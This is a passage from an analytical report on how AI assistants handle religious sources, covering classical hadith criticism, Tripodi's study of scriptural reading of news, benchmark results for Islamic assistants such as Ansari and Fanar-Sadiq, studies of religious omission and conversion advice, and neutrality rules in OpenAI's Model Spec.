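A forger could invent a chain, so the second step was to examine the people in it. Critics needed to know who each transmitter was, and by the mid-800s he counted as known only if at least two well-known people had transmitted from him. They then collected everything he had transmitted and compared it with what his teachers' other students reported. If the reports usually agreed, they considered him accurate. Critics also considered character, but it mattered less. Ismail ibn Ulayya once got so drunk that he had to be carried home on a donkey, and critics still accepted his hadith. Al-Shadhakuni had perhaps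 the best memory of his time, but critics excluded him because he altered hadith to fit the occasion. By the early tenth century, critics had a scale of eight ratings. Scholars could use a "reliable" transmitter's reports as proof without hesitation, a "weak" one's only to support other reports, and a liar's not at all.

The critic also checks that each person heard the report directly from the one before, using dates of death, places of residence and the exact wording. "He narrated to me" claims direct hearing, while "he said" may hide a missing link. The gap could be innocent. For example, a student who left a lesson to relieve himself might get the missed hadith from a classmate and leave out the classmate's name.

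One such phrase is important in the debate over whether Islam permits music. Al-Bukhari introduced the hadith about wine, silk and musical instruments with "Hisham ibn Ammar said". The 11th-century scholar Ibn Hazm, who allowed music, treated this as a break in the chain of transmission and rejected the report. Other scholars replied that al-Bukhari had met Hisham, and that other collections give the hadith with an unbroken chain. An assistant that writes "the hadith is in al-Bukhari and therefore authentic" leaves out this dispute, although most Sunni scholars do accept the hadith.

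In the third step, the critic looks for corroboration. Ibn Hibban, a tenth-century critic, imagined a report that Hammad says he heard from Ayyub, who heard it from Ibn Sirin, who heard it from Abu Hurayra, one of Muhammad's companions. None of Ayyub's other students knows it. Before condemning Hammad, the critic should check whether several of Hammad's own students transmit the report, because a single weak student may have made it up. Then he asks whether any reliable person besides Ayyub heard it from Ibn Sirin, whether anyone besides Ibn Sirin heard it from Abu Hurayra, and whether anyone besides Abu Hurayra heard it from Muhammad. A yes to any of these questions shows that the report has some earlier basis. If every answer is no and the report contradicts established ones from the same sources, it is a forgery.

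This procedure counts independent witnesses, whereas the language models in the repetition experiments mistakenly counted copies. It also allows exceptions. Critics accepted an uncorroborated report from Malik, a jurist and leading transmitter, that Muhammad entered Mecca wearing a helmet, because other people had confirmed so much of what Malik transmitted.

Scholars grade a hadith as sound, good, weak or forged. The grade depends mainly on its transmitters, as Hassan explains in an introduction to the subject.

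### The value of a short chain

Hadith scholars also prized chains with few links, a quality they called elevation. According to Dickinson's *Ibn al-Salah al-Shahrazuri and the isnad*, the 13th-century scholar Ibn al-Salah reasoned that fewer intermediaries leave fewer chances for error. This is the closeness rule with the added condition that every transmitter be reliable.

The condition matters because one unreliable transmitter can cancel the advantage of a short chain. Suppose a reliable transmitter passes on a report intact 95% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. A chain of six reliable people delivers it intact 74% of the time, but a chain of three with one unreliable member does so only 45% of the time. The critics let one weak transmitter lower the grade of the whole chain, which gives the same ranking here without the calculation.

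In later centuries, scholars pursued short chains for their own sake. By Ibn al-Salah's time, the main collections had long been in writing, and the people reciting them no longer guaranteed the text. Students still filled the classes because they wanted elevation, meaning a shorter chain back to Muhammad. Some chains were shortened by having a small child hear hadith from a very old man, which removed a generation but did little for accuracy. Dickinson concludes that elevation "made a mockery of textual transmission" and that its real value was spiritual, since a short chain brought the believer nearer to Muhammad, much as a relic did. The Damascus school that Ibn al-Salah directed also housed a sandal said to be the Prophet's. A review of Garrett Davidson's *Carrying on the Tradition* similarly describes the purpose of chains in this later period as radically different from their purpose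 in the first three centuries.

The most extreme case was Ratan, an Indian who was said to have met Muhammad and then lived for about 700 years. Anyone who heard a hadith from him in the 13th century would have had only one person between themselves and the Prophet. The critic al-Dhahabi called him a liar.

### Modern criticism and replies

Many modern historians doubt that the chains are a true record of who told whom. In 1950 Joseph Schacht argued that they "grew backwards". On his account, jurists first credited a view to a fairly recent authority, and later jurists extended the chain back to a companion and finally to Muhammad. Once critics demanded complete chains, people had a reason to fill the gaps. Schacht therefore reversed the traditional ranking and argued that the more perfect the chain, the later the report is likely to be.

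Defenders of the method answer that the critics knew about invented chains and so looked for corroboration. A forger who often credited famous teachers with sayings that their other students had never heard would soon stand out. This is a fair reply about habitual forgers, but it is weaker against someone who forged rarely, or who attached a new chain to a colleague's hadith, since the new chain would look like independent support.

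Some academic historians also think Schacht went too far. In 1996 Harald Motzki and Gregor Schoeler independently published a method that compares the chains with the wording. If all the versions that supposedly came through one student share a peculiar phrase that versions through another student lack, the report probably did travel along those lines. Such a pattern would be difficult to invent across many books. But the method usually traces a report back to the person from whom the lines branch out, who often lived a generation or more after Muhammad, and it doesn't show whether that person told the truth.

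The traditional critics could not test the first link either. By about 900, Sunnis held that all of Muhammad's companions were upright, and they counted as a companion any believer who had seen him even for a moment and died a Muslim. Yaqeen Institute gives a religious reason for this, which is that the Qur'an praises the first Muslims, and a practical one, which is that the earliest critics had met hardly any companions and could not check them. A historian who does not share the belief has no reason to exempt these witnesses from scrutiny. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two approaches, because better data about later transmitters would not resolve it.

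Whether a hadith is a primary or secondary source therefore depends on who is judging it. A Sunni who accepts its chain of transmission treats the report about instruments as testimony of what Muhammad said, while a sceptical historian treats it as first-hand evidence of what Muslims were teaching a century or two later.

Little argues that Sunni scholars gradually lost the ability to compare transmissions on the scale that early critics did, and that modern scholars often apply old verdicts without knowing the reasoning behind them. An assistant that copies the grade "sound" from a hadith website does the same. It should at least name the scholar who gave the grade, since critics often disagreed.

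### Confessional and academic authority

A mufti, bishop or rabbi has confessional authority, meaning the standing within a community to state or apply its teaching. A historian has academic authority, which comes from methods and evidence that people of any faith or none can examine. Having one kind of authority doesn't confer the other, so a bishop's office gives him no special knowledge of Egyptian archaeology and an Egyptologist cannot issue a ruling on Passover.

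The two kinds of source can also affect an assistant's wording. In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm asked DeepSeek about a hadith, and the answer referred to "Prophet Muhammad (peace be upon him)". Holm thinks the model may have picked up the phrase from religious sources. A Muslim reader may find it respectful, while others may wonder whose view they are reading.

Scholars of religion have long argued about how much say believers should have in descriptions of their faith. The Canadian historian of religion Wilfred Cantwell Smith held in 1959 that a statement about a religion is valid only if its believers can accept it. The American historian Bruce Lincoln took nearly the opposite view in 1996, arguing that scholars who let the people they study set the terms have stopped doing scholarship. Smith had good reason for his rule, since outsiders had often described religions in ways their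 members could not recognise. Lincoln's worry is also reasonable, because religious leaders may prefer an account that leaves out dissenters or an embarrassing history.

Smith's rule works well for questions about what a religion teaches. If practising Catholics say that an answer has misdescribed the Mass, the answer is probably wrong. To satisfy the rule, an answer has to attribute disputed rulings. Muslims who permit music would not accept "Islam forbids music", but nearly everyone could accept that a named jurist forbids it. The rule works badly for history, because a believer's objection is not evidence about what archaeologists found in the Sinai.

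Assistants should not assume that insiders are biased and outsiders accurate. Yaqeen Institute writes from within Islam and Little as an academic historian, yet both conclude that corroboration mattered far more to the early hadith critics than piety. Little says the critics usually rejected hadith with openly sectarian content. Yaqeen Institute stresses their tolerance, citing a hadith in praise of Ali, a revered figure for Shiites, that a leading Sunni collector accepted from a known Shiite. This example is compatible with Little's claim, but it shows that the critics did not always reject such hadith.

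### Reading the news like scripture

Habits of reading scripture can also influence how people look for information on other subjects. For *Searching for Alternative Facts*, Tripodi spent eight months in 2017 and early 2018 with two Republican groups in Virginia, one of women and one of college students. She attended their meetings, church services and Bible studies, and interviewed 30 people, most of them conservative Christians. At one Bible study, about 30 people spent an hour on some 20 lines of text. She also saw a pastor take the group through a few lines of a tax bill in the same way, then tell them to read the bill at home and "do our own research" instead of trusting the press.

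Tripodi calls this practice scriptural inference. People take an original text as the standard of truth and compare the news with it. They read the Constitution and Donald Trump's speeches this way. Many actively followed outlets across the political range, and one congressional staffer tried to hear or read a speech in full before looking at any commentary.

The method can catch a misquotation but is less good at settling what words mean or imply. A retired pastor challenged Tripodi to find the separation of church and state in the Constitution, and he was right that the phrase is not there. But American courts decide what the First Amendment requires, and their long record of interpretation is not in the text itself. The dispute resembles the one between Protestants and Catholics. Columbia Journalism Review gives another example, a 2018 remark by Trump that Democrats took as an insult to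 all illegal immigrants and Republicans took as a reference to the gang MS-13. A transcript of what came just before the remark supports the Republican reading, but it cannot show what he hoped listeners would hear.

The method also fails when no original is available. Several people Tripodi interviewed dismissed the investigation into Russia and the Trump campaign as fake news partly because they had no documents to compare with the coverage. Investigators often keep their evidence private until they finish, so the lack of published documents was little evidence of whether the allegations were true.

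When these readers did their own research, all of them started with Google, and many took a high ranking as a sign of accuracy. They often typed in phrases from the speeches or stories they wanted to check. Tripodi tried similar searches in January 2018. "NFL ratings down", which matched Trump's claim that protests by players were driving viewers away, returned headlines about falling audiences, while "NFL ratings up" returned headlines about fans who still supported the league. A search for "Northam Fake Chinese Company", about an attack on the Democratic candidate for governor, returned a local newspaper and a fact-check. When she added "1.4 million", a figure from the attack advertisement, the results leaned Republican.

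People who thought they were checking a claim against independent sources mostly found pages that repeated its wording. One woman took the lack of other views in her results as confirmation that she was right. Assistants that copy a user's phrase into a query run the same risk.

The searches are only an illustration, since Tripodi ran just a handful on her own account and Google may have shown other people different results. She did not study liberals, though she suspects they use Google much the same way. The interviews are better evidence of how people describe their reading than of what they do, and she acknowledges that some may never have opened the originals. Her later book, *The Propagandists' Playbook*, develops the argument that media literacy can itself spread disinformation with the help of search engines.

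Publishers can take advantage of readers who trust exact words. PragerU, a conservative video producer popular with both groups, sent its subscribers an email that quoted BuzzFeed calling it "one of the biggest, most influential forces in online media". The quotation was accurate, but the email did not mention that it came from a critical article about how PragerU wins people over.

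## How assistants handle religious questions in use and in tests

The simplest way to keep an assistant off unreliable religious websites is to let it search only a closed collection, which is a fixed set of texts. The best-documented example is Ansari, an Islamic assistant that has run since June 2023 and had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages by March 2026. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) built the assistant and describe its design, use and test results in *Ansari*. Because they built it, their paper is a good source on how it works, but their claims about how well it works call for more caution.

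They mainly wanted to stop models from inventing religious texts and rules. They report that as late as mid-2025, ChatGPT told users that washing the knees was a preferred part of the ablution before prayer, a claim that no verse, hadith or school of law supports.

### Ansari's four collections

Ansari has four search tools, one for each collection, and cannot search the open web. The shares below come from a sample of 22,081 conversations:

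| Collection | What a search returns | Conversations that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Qur'an | Verses in Arabic and English, with their numbers | 51.6% |
| Hadith | Reports with their collection, number and grade | 43.8% |
| Encyclopedia of Islamic law (about 18,000 pages) | Passages on legal rulings | 34.1% |
| Encyclopedia of exegesis | Commentary on particular verses | 3.2% |

When someone asks whether Islam allows music, Ansari passes the question to a general model, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with a description of the tools. The model either answers or runs a search, and after each search it reads the results and chooses again. It can therefore look up a hadith on instruments, then consult the law encyclopedia about it. It can make at most ten searches per question, after which it has to answer from what it has found, and it can use the same tool at most three times in a row. The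 developers set these limits to control cost and delay, but the limit on repeated use may also widen the range of sources a little, because a model that has searched the hadith three times in a row has to try another collection or stop searching.

Choosing the texts in advance still leaves the problem of ranking them. Ansari relies on outside search services to find passages in each collection, and those services could rank the passages of an 18,000-page encyclopedia in many different ways.

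The prompt, which the developers publish, sets the rest of the policy. It describes Ansari as an assistant in the Sunni tradition. The model may cite the Qur'an, hadith and law encyclopedia only from search results, and it may not credit a view to a scholar without a reference. If it is unsure about a hadith, it should say so. Where scholars disagree, it should present the main positions and emphasise any consensus. It should not present minority opinions as mainstream or declare one legitimate position correct. Answers about what is obligatory or forbidden must rest on direct evidence.

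Most of this suits the question about music, but the rule on minority opinions is harder to apply because the result depends on which jurists the model counts. Most medieval jurists forbade musical instruments, so a model that counts them would play down the permissive view, even though Egypt's official muftis now hold a version of it.

The usage figures also suggest that Ansari searches scripture more often than scholars' interpretations of it. It searches the Qur'an and hadith more than the law encyclopedia, and hardly ever searches the exegesis. As the previous section explained, going straight to the text is closer to how Salafis work than to how followers of the four schools do. But the figures do not show what people asked, and some requests, such as one for a verse about patience, can be answered without a jurist's interpretation.

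### How Ansari did in tests

Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, wrote 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Qur'an, hadith and Sunni law, and tested 26 models. Each model had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers mention no web search. Ansari later went to the top of their public leaderboard:

| System | Qur'an | Hadith | Law | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
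| Ansari | 99.5% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 83.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 85.4% | 84.9% | 86.2% |

Ansari's lead over Gemini 3 Flash is tiny, and Ansari did worse on law. Ansari also runs on a newer version of Gemini. Kadous and colleagues don't report how that version scores without the search tools, so the whole lead could come from the newer model.

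In the part of the test closest to judging sources, models graded about 1,000 hadith as sound, good, weak or fabricated. Gemini 3 Flash got 82.9% right and GPT-5 76.1%. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can assess a report. The researchers had removed the chains of transmitters, on which a hadith's grade mainly depends, so a model could only recall the grade or guess it from the wording. The "fabricated" hadith were lines from Arabic poems, which are much easier to spot than a competent forgery.

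Ansari's results on a second test were less favourable. For *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put 718 questions from 38 legal texts in seven schools, including Shi'i ones, to nine general models without retrieval. They later ran the same questions on Ansari themselves, which makes this the most independent evidence about it. Ansari answered 64.5% correctly, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5 and 65.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its hallucination rate was 21.4%, compared with 21.3% for GPT-5 and 19.2% for Claude. Hallucinations here include invented rulings and opinions credited to the wrong scholar, which are the errors Ansari's developers most wanted to prevent.

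The likely reason is that many of the questions are about books Ansari does not have. In 267 of them, the model has to say whether a particular legal text deals with a particular concept. An encyclopedia of law may cite that text, but it seldom reproduces enough of it to answer the question. Ansari also did badly (43.6%) on questions that needed precise details, such as the conditions for a valid contract, but the general models did badly on these too. A closed collection can keep a model from making things up only about what the collection contains. The rule against unsupported claims should have made Ansari decline to answer questions about anything else, but it declined just 0.4% of the time.

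Ansari challenged 96.1% of questions with false premises, and GPT-5 challenged 82.4%. One such question calls a famous Hanafi work Maliki and asks what makes its method typical of the Maliki school. There were only 51 of these questions, so the difference is seven questions.

Kadous and colleagues rely most on a smaller trial during Ramadan, in which people rated 34 of Ansari's answers and found no fabrications. That is encouraging, but a system that fabricates something in 8% of its answers would still have about a 6% chance of giving 34 answers without a fabrication. User feedback also showed that Ansari had given people the previous year's dates for Ramadan, an error that a web search could have prevented.

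An assistant's prompt may matter as much as its collection of texts. *JaleesBench* (2026), which Kadous co-wrote, tests whether an assistant keeps to an appropriate position when a user pushes back. Adding one page of instructions raised Ansari's score from 0.48 to 0.84, with no change to its texts.

### A lean towards one school

IslamicMMLU also has 800 questions on which every answer is correct. Each question asks for the ruling on a topic without naming a school, and its four options are the rulings of four different Sunni schools. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to that, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time.

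Abdelaal and colleagues say that only Claude Opus 4.5's lean remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. This is hard to reconcile with their figure for GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, it chose the Hanbali option about 285 times, far more than chance would produce. The ranking of models by bias therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

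On these questions Ansari leaned towards the Shafi'i school. Kadous and colleagues report the lean but not its size, and nobody has established the cause. It could be the collection, the way the outside services rank passages, the prompt or the underlying model. The near-even result for Gemini 3 Flash makes the model a slightly less likely cause, though Ansari uses a different version. Regularly searching hadith may also contribute. The school's founder, al-Shafi'i, argued that a sound hadith should override local practice, so a model that reasons directly from hadith might often reach Shafi'i rulings. This is only a guess, because such a model should also reach Hanbali rulings.

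The lean appeared, whatever its cause, even though the system's prompt forbids favoring one legitimate position over another. Choosing respectable sources in advance did not make the answers even-handed, and it makes a lean harder for users to notice because every citation leads to a text they respect. A Maliki who asks a quick question could follow a Shafi'i rule without knowing that the schools differ.

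The practical effect may be smaller than the test suggests, because the test allows only a one-letter answer, while Ansari is normally instructed to set out the main positions. Checking this would require examining its ordinary answers on disputed topics, and the developers have not published such an analysis.

A model that relies on its training text is biased too. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) asked models for the rulings of each Sunni school. They don't mention web search. In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56% of questions about Hanafi rulings but only 37% of those about Maliki rulings. They suspect that there is more Hanafi material online. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the same imbalance would affect an assistant that searches the web today.

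Elmahjub and colleagues mention a sensible recommendation from Malaysian scholars that an Islamic assistant should either say which tradition it follows or draw its answer from several. Ansari partly follows this by calling itself Sunni. Shi'i users then at least know what to expect, but Sunni users don't learn which school its answers favor.

### Sorting the question first

Fanar-Sadiq, the Islamic assistant from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, also uses only sources its developers selected. Unlike Ansari, it sorts each question into one of nine types before searching. Abbas and colleagues, who built it, give "What is the ruling on music in Islam?" as an example of a question about law. Such questions go to a module that retrieves up to 12 documents and prompts the model to rank the Qur'an first, then sound hadith, scholarly consensus and analogy, and to acknowledge conflicts between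 sources.

A request for a verse goes to a database that returns the stored text, so the model can't misquote it. Other types of request cover general knowledge about Islam, prayer times, the calendar, supplications, greetings, inheritance and zakat, the yearly alms that Muslims owe on their wealth.

Different questions need different primary sources, so sorting questions by type and sending them to different modules is a good approach. The sorter chose the right type for 90.1% of about 700 real questions. Errors in the remaining tenth could be serious, for instance if a question about dividing an estate went to the module that writes prose instead of the one that calculates shares.

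The ranking of sources also reflects a particular position, that of standard Sunni theory. Ibn Hazm, the medieval jurist who allowed music, rejected analogy altogether, as do most Twelver Shi'is. Analogy ranks last, so this disagreement probably changes few answers.

The two calculators treat disagreement differently. The inheritance calculator shows the schools' results side by side. The zakat calculator needs a threshold for the wealth that makes a person liable, which scholars set at the value of either 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. Fanar-Sadiq uses whichever is lower, on the view that this helps the poor. Silver is far cheaper, so its threshold is lower, and a user whose savings fall between the two is told that zakat is due, although scholars who use gold would say it is not. The developers could easily show both results for zakat too.

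Across five tests, Fanar-Sadiq averaged 76.5%, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 79.6%. It did best relative to the general models on open-ended questions with one short correct answer, scoring 65.4% to Gemini 3 Pro's 56.6%. The general models had no retrieval or web search, so these results do not show whether Fanar-Sadiq would beat an ordinary assistant with search switched on.

### One search or several

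Those open-ended questions come from IslamicFaithQA, a benchmark of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark and uses it to compare two ways of searching. In the first, the system finds the five Qur'an verses most similar to the question and gives them to the model, which then answers. In the second, the model runs its own searches, reads particular verses and searches again if it needs to. Both methods search only the Qur'an, divided into its 6,236 verses, rather than the web.

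| Model | No search | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with extra training | 30.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

On one question, about when the time for the dawn prayer begins, Qwen3-4B confused dawn with sunrise after a single search. With repeated searches, it gave the correct answer, true dawn, and cited verse 2:187. However, repeated searching used three times as much text and took about 3.5 seconds per question instead of half a second.

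Better evidence may not explain the whole gain. Many of the questions concern inheritance law, later jurisprudence or the life of Muhammad, and the Qur'an has little detail on some of these. Repeated searching also gives a model more steps in which to think. Bhatia and colleagues did not test a model that had the extra steps without the searches, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

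The study also left out questions with more than one valid answer because these are hard to grade. Its results therefore apply to questions about the dawn prayer, for example, but not to questions about music, which have several valid answers.

Elmahjub and colleagues describe a more restrictive design that already exists in Saudi Arabia. The "Fatwa Robot" gives only fatwas that scholars have already checked, and it connects the user to a live scholar when those fatwas don't cover the question. It almost never invents a ruling, but it repeats the views of the scholars who did the checking.

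Other religions have similar products, such as Magisterium AI, which answers questions about Catholicism from Church documents. A limited search of research papers found no description of a Christian assistant as detailed as the descriptions of Ansari and Fanar-Sadiq, and the search did not cover Jewish assistants. Catholic developers would have an easier time choosing texts than Jewish developers, who would have to decide how much authority to give the Talmud.

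### When the user does not mention religion

People who open Ansari want an Islamic answer. General assistants also receive questions about grief, marriage or guilt from people who don't mention their faith, and the assistant has to decide whether religion is relevant.

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gathered 343 questions, mainly from real conversations with ChatGPT, and asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to mention religious ideas, practices or leaders. The typical rating was about 3, or "maybe", on a five-point scale. The researchers belong to a consortium that includes several religiously affiliated universities, among them Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva.

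The researchers kept the 150 questions where models' behavior differed most from these expectations and named the set the AllFaith benchmark. They asked 27 models each question once, with no system prompt and no mention of web search. Another model scored each answer 1 if it referred to religion in any way, even by suggesting prayer or meditation, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.084, meaning that about one answer in twelve referred to religion.

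That number does not measure how often assistants mention religion on everyday moral questions, because the researchers dropped many of the questions on which models mentioned it more. The scoring may also have been too strict in places. The paper presents one GPT-5.4 answer as silent on religion, even though the answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

The survey is weak evidence of what people want from an assistant, because respondents were asked what they would expect to hear in a conversation "between two ordinary people". Someone may well expect a neighbour to bring up God after a funeral without wanting a chatbot to do it. Across all 343 questions, the models' behaviour correlated only weakly with people's expectations (0.257), so assistants do seem poor at identifying when people think religion is relevant.

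The paper is inconsistent about when models are least likely to mention religion. According to the abstract, they bring it up more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief and marriage. But the main results section reports relatively high scores for grief and low ones for meaning and purpose. Until the researchers explain this discrepancy, the low overall score is safer to rely on than the differences between topics.

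### Bias or restraint

Wingate and colleagues argue that leaving religion out is a form of bias. In their informal tests, models often suggested seeing a friend, teacher or coach but rarely a priest or imam, and recommended meditation but not prayer. Most people in the world identify with a religion, and many rely on it most in a crisis. An assistant that always gives secular advice favors some kinds of help over others, even if nobody at the company intended it.

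There is also a reasonable case for not bringing up religion when the user hasn't. An unprompted suggestion to pray could feel like preaching, and the assistant would have to choose which religion or religions to mention, usually without knowing what the user believes. Mentioning only Christianity to an American would favour the majority, and listing six faiths to someone whose mother has just died would be absurd.

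Whether an answer should include religious views depends a good deal on the question. AllFaith includes "How old is the universe?", and the paper marks GPT-5.4 down for replying that it is about 13.8 billion years old without mentioning creation stories or young-earth creationism. GPT-5.4 was right to leave them out, because the question has an empirical answer and what survey respondents expect to hear does not change the evidence. Adding young-earth creationism would risk false balance.

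The question "What happens after we die?" is different, because many of the answers people have given come from religious traditions. A reply that described only the biology would leave out much of what the user probably wants to know and fail to represent the range of views.

The practical questions fall between these. A person who feels guilty about the past year may find confession or repentance more useful than a list of goals, or may find the suggestion irritating. If an assistant is already listing people to talk to, it can add "or a religious leader, if you have one" without endorsing any belief. Naming therapists and coaches while leaving out clergy is hard to justify as caution. Before making more specific religious suggestions, it makes sense for the assistant to ask about the user's faith or wait until the user mentions one.

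Waiting works only if the assistant then uses what it has learned. *FaithfulBench* (2026) tests this by giving models the same dilemma with the user's faith unstated, with it stated, and with an added guide from that tradition. It measures whether the advice supports the user's professed faith, but not how an assistant chooses sources.

### Advice on changing religion

When a user asks about converting, an assistant can't avoid the subject of religion. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, tested whether models respond alike to moves in either direction between two groups. In one prompt, for example, a lifelong Catholic says they feel drawn to Buddhism and asks for the model's thoughts. Another prompt swaps the two religions. The study tested 20 models on all 182 possible moves among 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. The models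 had no tools, so they could not search the web.

GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people scored 28 of the answers as a check, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-5.4's. For each religion, the researchers then calculated:

preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving

If a model's answers average 5 when people want to become Sikh and 4 when they want to stop being Sikh, its preference for Sikhism is +1. A model scores zero if its answers are equally warm, or equally cautious, about joining and leaving.

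None of the models was even-handed. On average, they most favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and least favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Claude models tended to discourage conversions in general, while the others tended to encourage them. Grok 4.20 had by far the largest asymmetries.

The models disagreed more than the averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it, so Buddhism appeared neutral on average. For nine of the 14 groups, fewer than three-quarters of the models agreed on whether to favour or disfavour the group. The researchers infer that the companies' later training shapes these answers, since raw training text is unlikely to account for all the differences. That is plausible, though they did not test it.

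Israelsen and colleagues avoid calling the asymmetries bias. Some religions seek converts and others do not, and people who leave some groups lose their families. When a Jewish user considered joining Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of failed prophecies and said that former members report serious psychological harm. If those statements are accurate, omitting them to make the answers symmetrical would not help the user.

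Users cannot check the claims in an answer given without search. The claim about former members could rest on careful surveys or on angry forum posts, and the user has no way to tell which. It also matters whether the model looks equally hard for the costs of leaving other religions. A test of this should check whether the model applies the same standard of evidence in both directions, which seems a better measure than symmetry of tone.

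Llama 4 Maverick suggested that a Catholic drawn to agnosticism explore their doubts through prayer, scripture and talks with spiritual leaders. These sources are all on the religious side of the question. It could also have suggested a book by an agnostic, or a conversation with someone who had moved from Catholicism to agnosticism.

### Which religious sites assistants cite

None of these studies reports what happens when an assistant searches the open web on a religious question. A limited search of research papers found no audit of which religious sites assistants cite, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that Google's AI Overviews often cite Quora on religion, but this finding doesn't show who wrote the posts or what tradition they came from.

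The existing tests leave important questions open. A high score on IslamicMMLU shows that a model can recognise the right ruling among four options, but with search on, it might copy a ruling from whichever fatwa site ranks first. Ansari's lean was measurable because its answers could be matched to schools of Islamic law. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT or Claude has a similar lean when it searches, or whether the lean changes with the language of the question. AllFaith counts any mention of religion, so a careful summary of Catholic teaching and a passing reference to meditation score the same.

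A useful audit would put questions such as "Is music allowed in Islam?" and "Did the Exodus happen?" to named versions of several assistants with search on. It would repeat them in different languages and save the queries, results and citations. People who know the traditions would then record who runs each cited site, which school or denomination it belongs to, and whether its authority is confessional or academic. They would also check that each cited page supports the sentence it is cited for.

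Labelling would be the hardest part. A Salafi and a Hanafi could easily agree on who runs a fatwa site but disagree about whether it deserves to be cited, so the audit should publish both judgments instead of averaging them.

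## How neutrality rules and source credibility interact

An assistant has to write one answer, unlike an audit, which can publish conflicting judgments of a source. Developers usually tell assistants to be neutral, but people use that word for at least three rules. An equal-space rule gives each side the same space. A due-weight rule gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Under a no-verdict rule, the assistant describes the views without saying which is right.

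Equal space and due weight govern how much space an answer gives each view, while the no-verdict rule governs its conclusion, so a writer can combine the no-verdict rule with either of the others. A court gives both parties a similar hearing and then rules for one. An encyclopaedia can spend most of an article on one view without endorsing it. Due weight is the hardest of these rules to apply because it is the only one that requires judging sources. It is also the easiest to attack, because a side that gets less space can blame whoever judged the sources.

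The rules lead to quite different answers on the four example questions:

| Question | Equal space | Due weight | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does homeopathy work better than placebo? | Half the answer defends homeopathy | Reviews of trials dominate | The user never learns that the answer is no |
| What does Islam teach about music? | Half forbids and half permits | The shares depend on whose jurists count | Works well |
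| Did the Exodus happen? | The literal account gets half | Doubts about a mass departure dominate | The whole story looks equally uncertain |
| Should abortion be legal? | Works fairly well | No agreed body of sources sets the shares | Works well |

Due weight is the only neutrality rule that gives a good answer on homeopathy, yet it is the least useful one on abortion. Doctors can say how safe the procedure is, but no group of experts has the standing to settle whether it should be legal. A poll would show what share of people hold each view, but a law's popularity is not evidence that it is just.

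A verdict can also cover part of a question. On the Exodus, an assistant can reject a departure on the biblical scale and still leave open a smaller one. Under a strict no-verdict rule, it would report both points as "scholars disagree". On whether Islam permits music, an equal-space rule requires someone to decide what the sides are. Dividing the answer evenly between permission and prohibition would put a jurist who allows only the frame drum at weddings in the same half as a Sufi who uses music in worship.

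### What current rules require

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) set different rules for different kinds of question. Models should answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they should describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance, though they should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. Where a topic has several significant views, they should present the strongest arguments for each and divide attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI also warned against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

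The most widely accepted view is not always the one with the best evidence. Far more people believe in a literal Exodus than have studied the archaeology of the Sinai. The passage on proportion leaves unclear whether acceptance or evidence should take priority, although the instruction on factual questions favours evidence. For abortion, acceptance is the easier measure to apply, and it varies a lot between countries.

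The objectivity rule is also only a default. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who has the model argue against affirmative action, possibly without the user knowing. A manufacturer of homeopathic remedies could presumably have the model answer from a homeopath's point of view in the same way. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it does not want outside customisation to leave out information that users need to form an informed opinion.

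The first Model Spec, from 2024, came closer than the 2025 version to a rule against giving any verdict. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and OpenAI's preferred reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a critique of the 2024 version, proposed separating factual claims from value judgments, which is roughly what the 2025 version does.

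OpenAI rewrote the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity is still the default, but the model can take a side when asked (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). 林 (2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*) adds that the request must be explicit, and that the model should not adopt a viewpoint because it guesses the user would like it. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a good guide to the policy, if not to its exact terms. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

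The rule against guessing is useful for religious questions because the new Spec also tells the model how to use past chats and memories. If an assistant remembers that a user once asked how Hanafis pray, it would be helpful to mention the Hanafi ruling on music. But leaving out the other schools would give the user a viewpoint they had not asked for.

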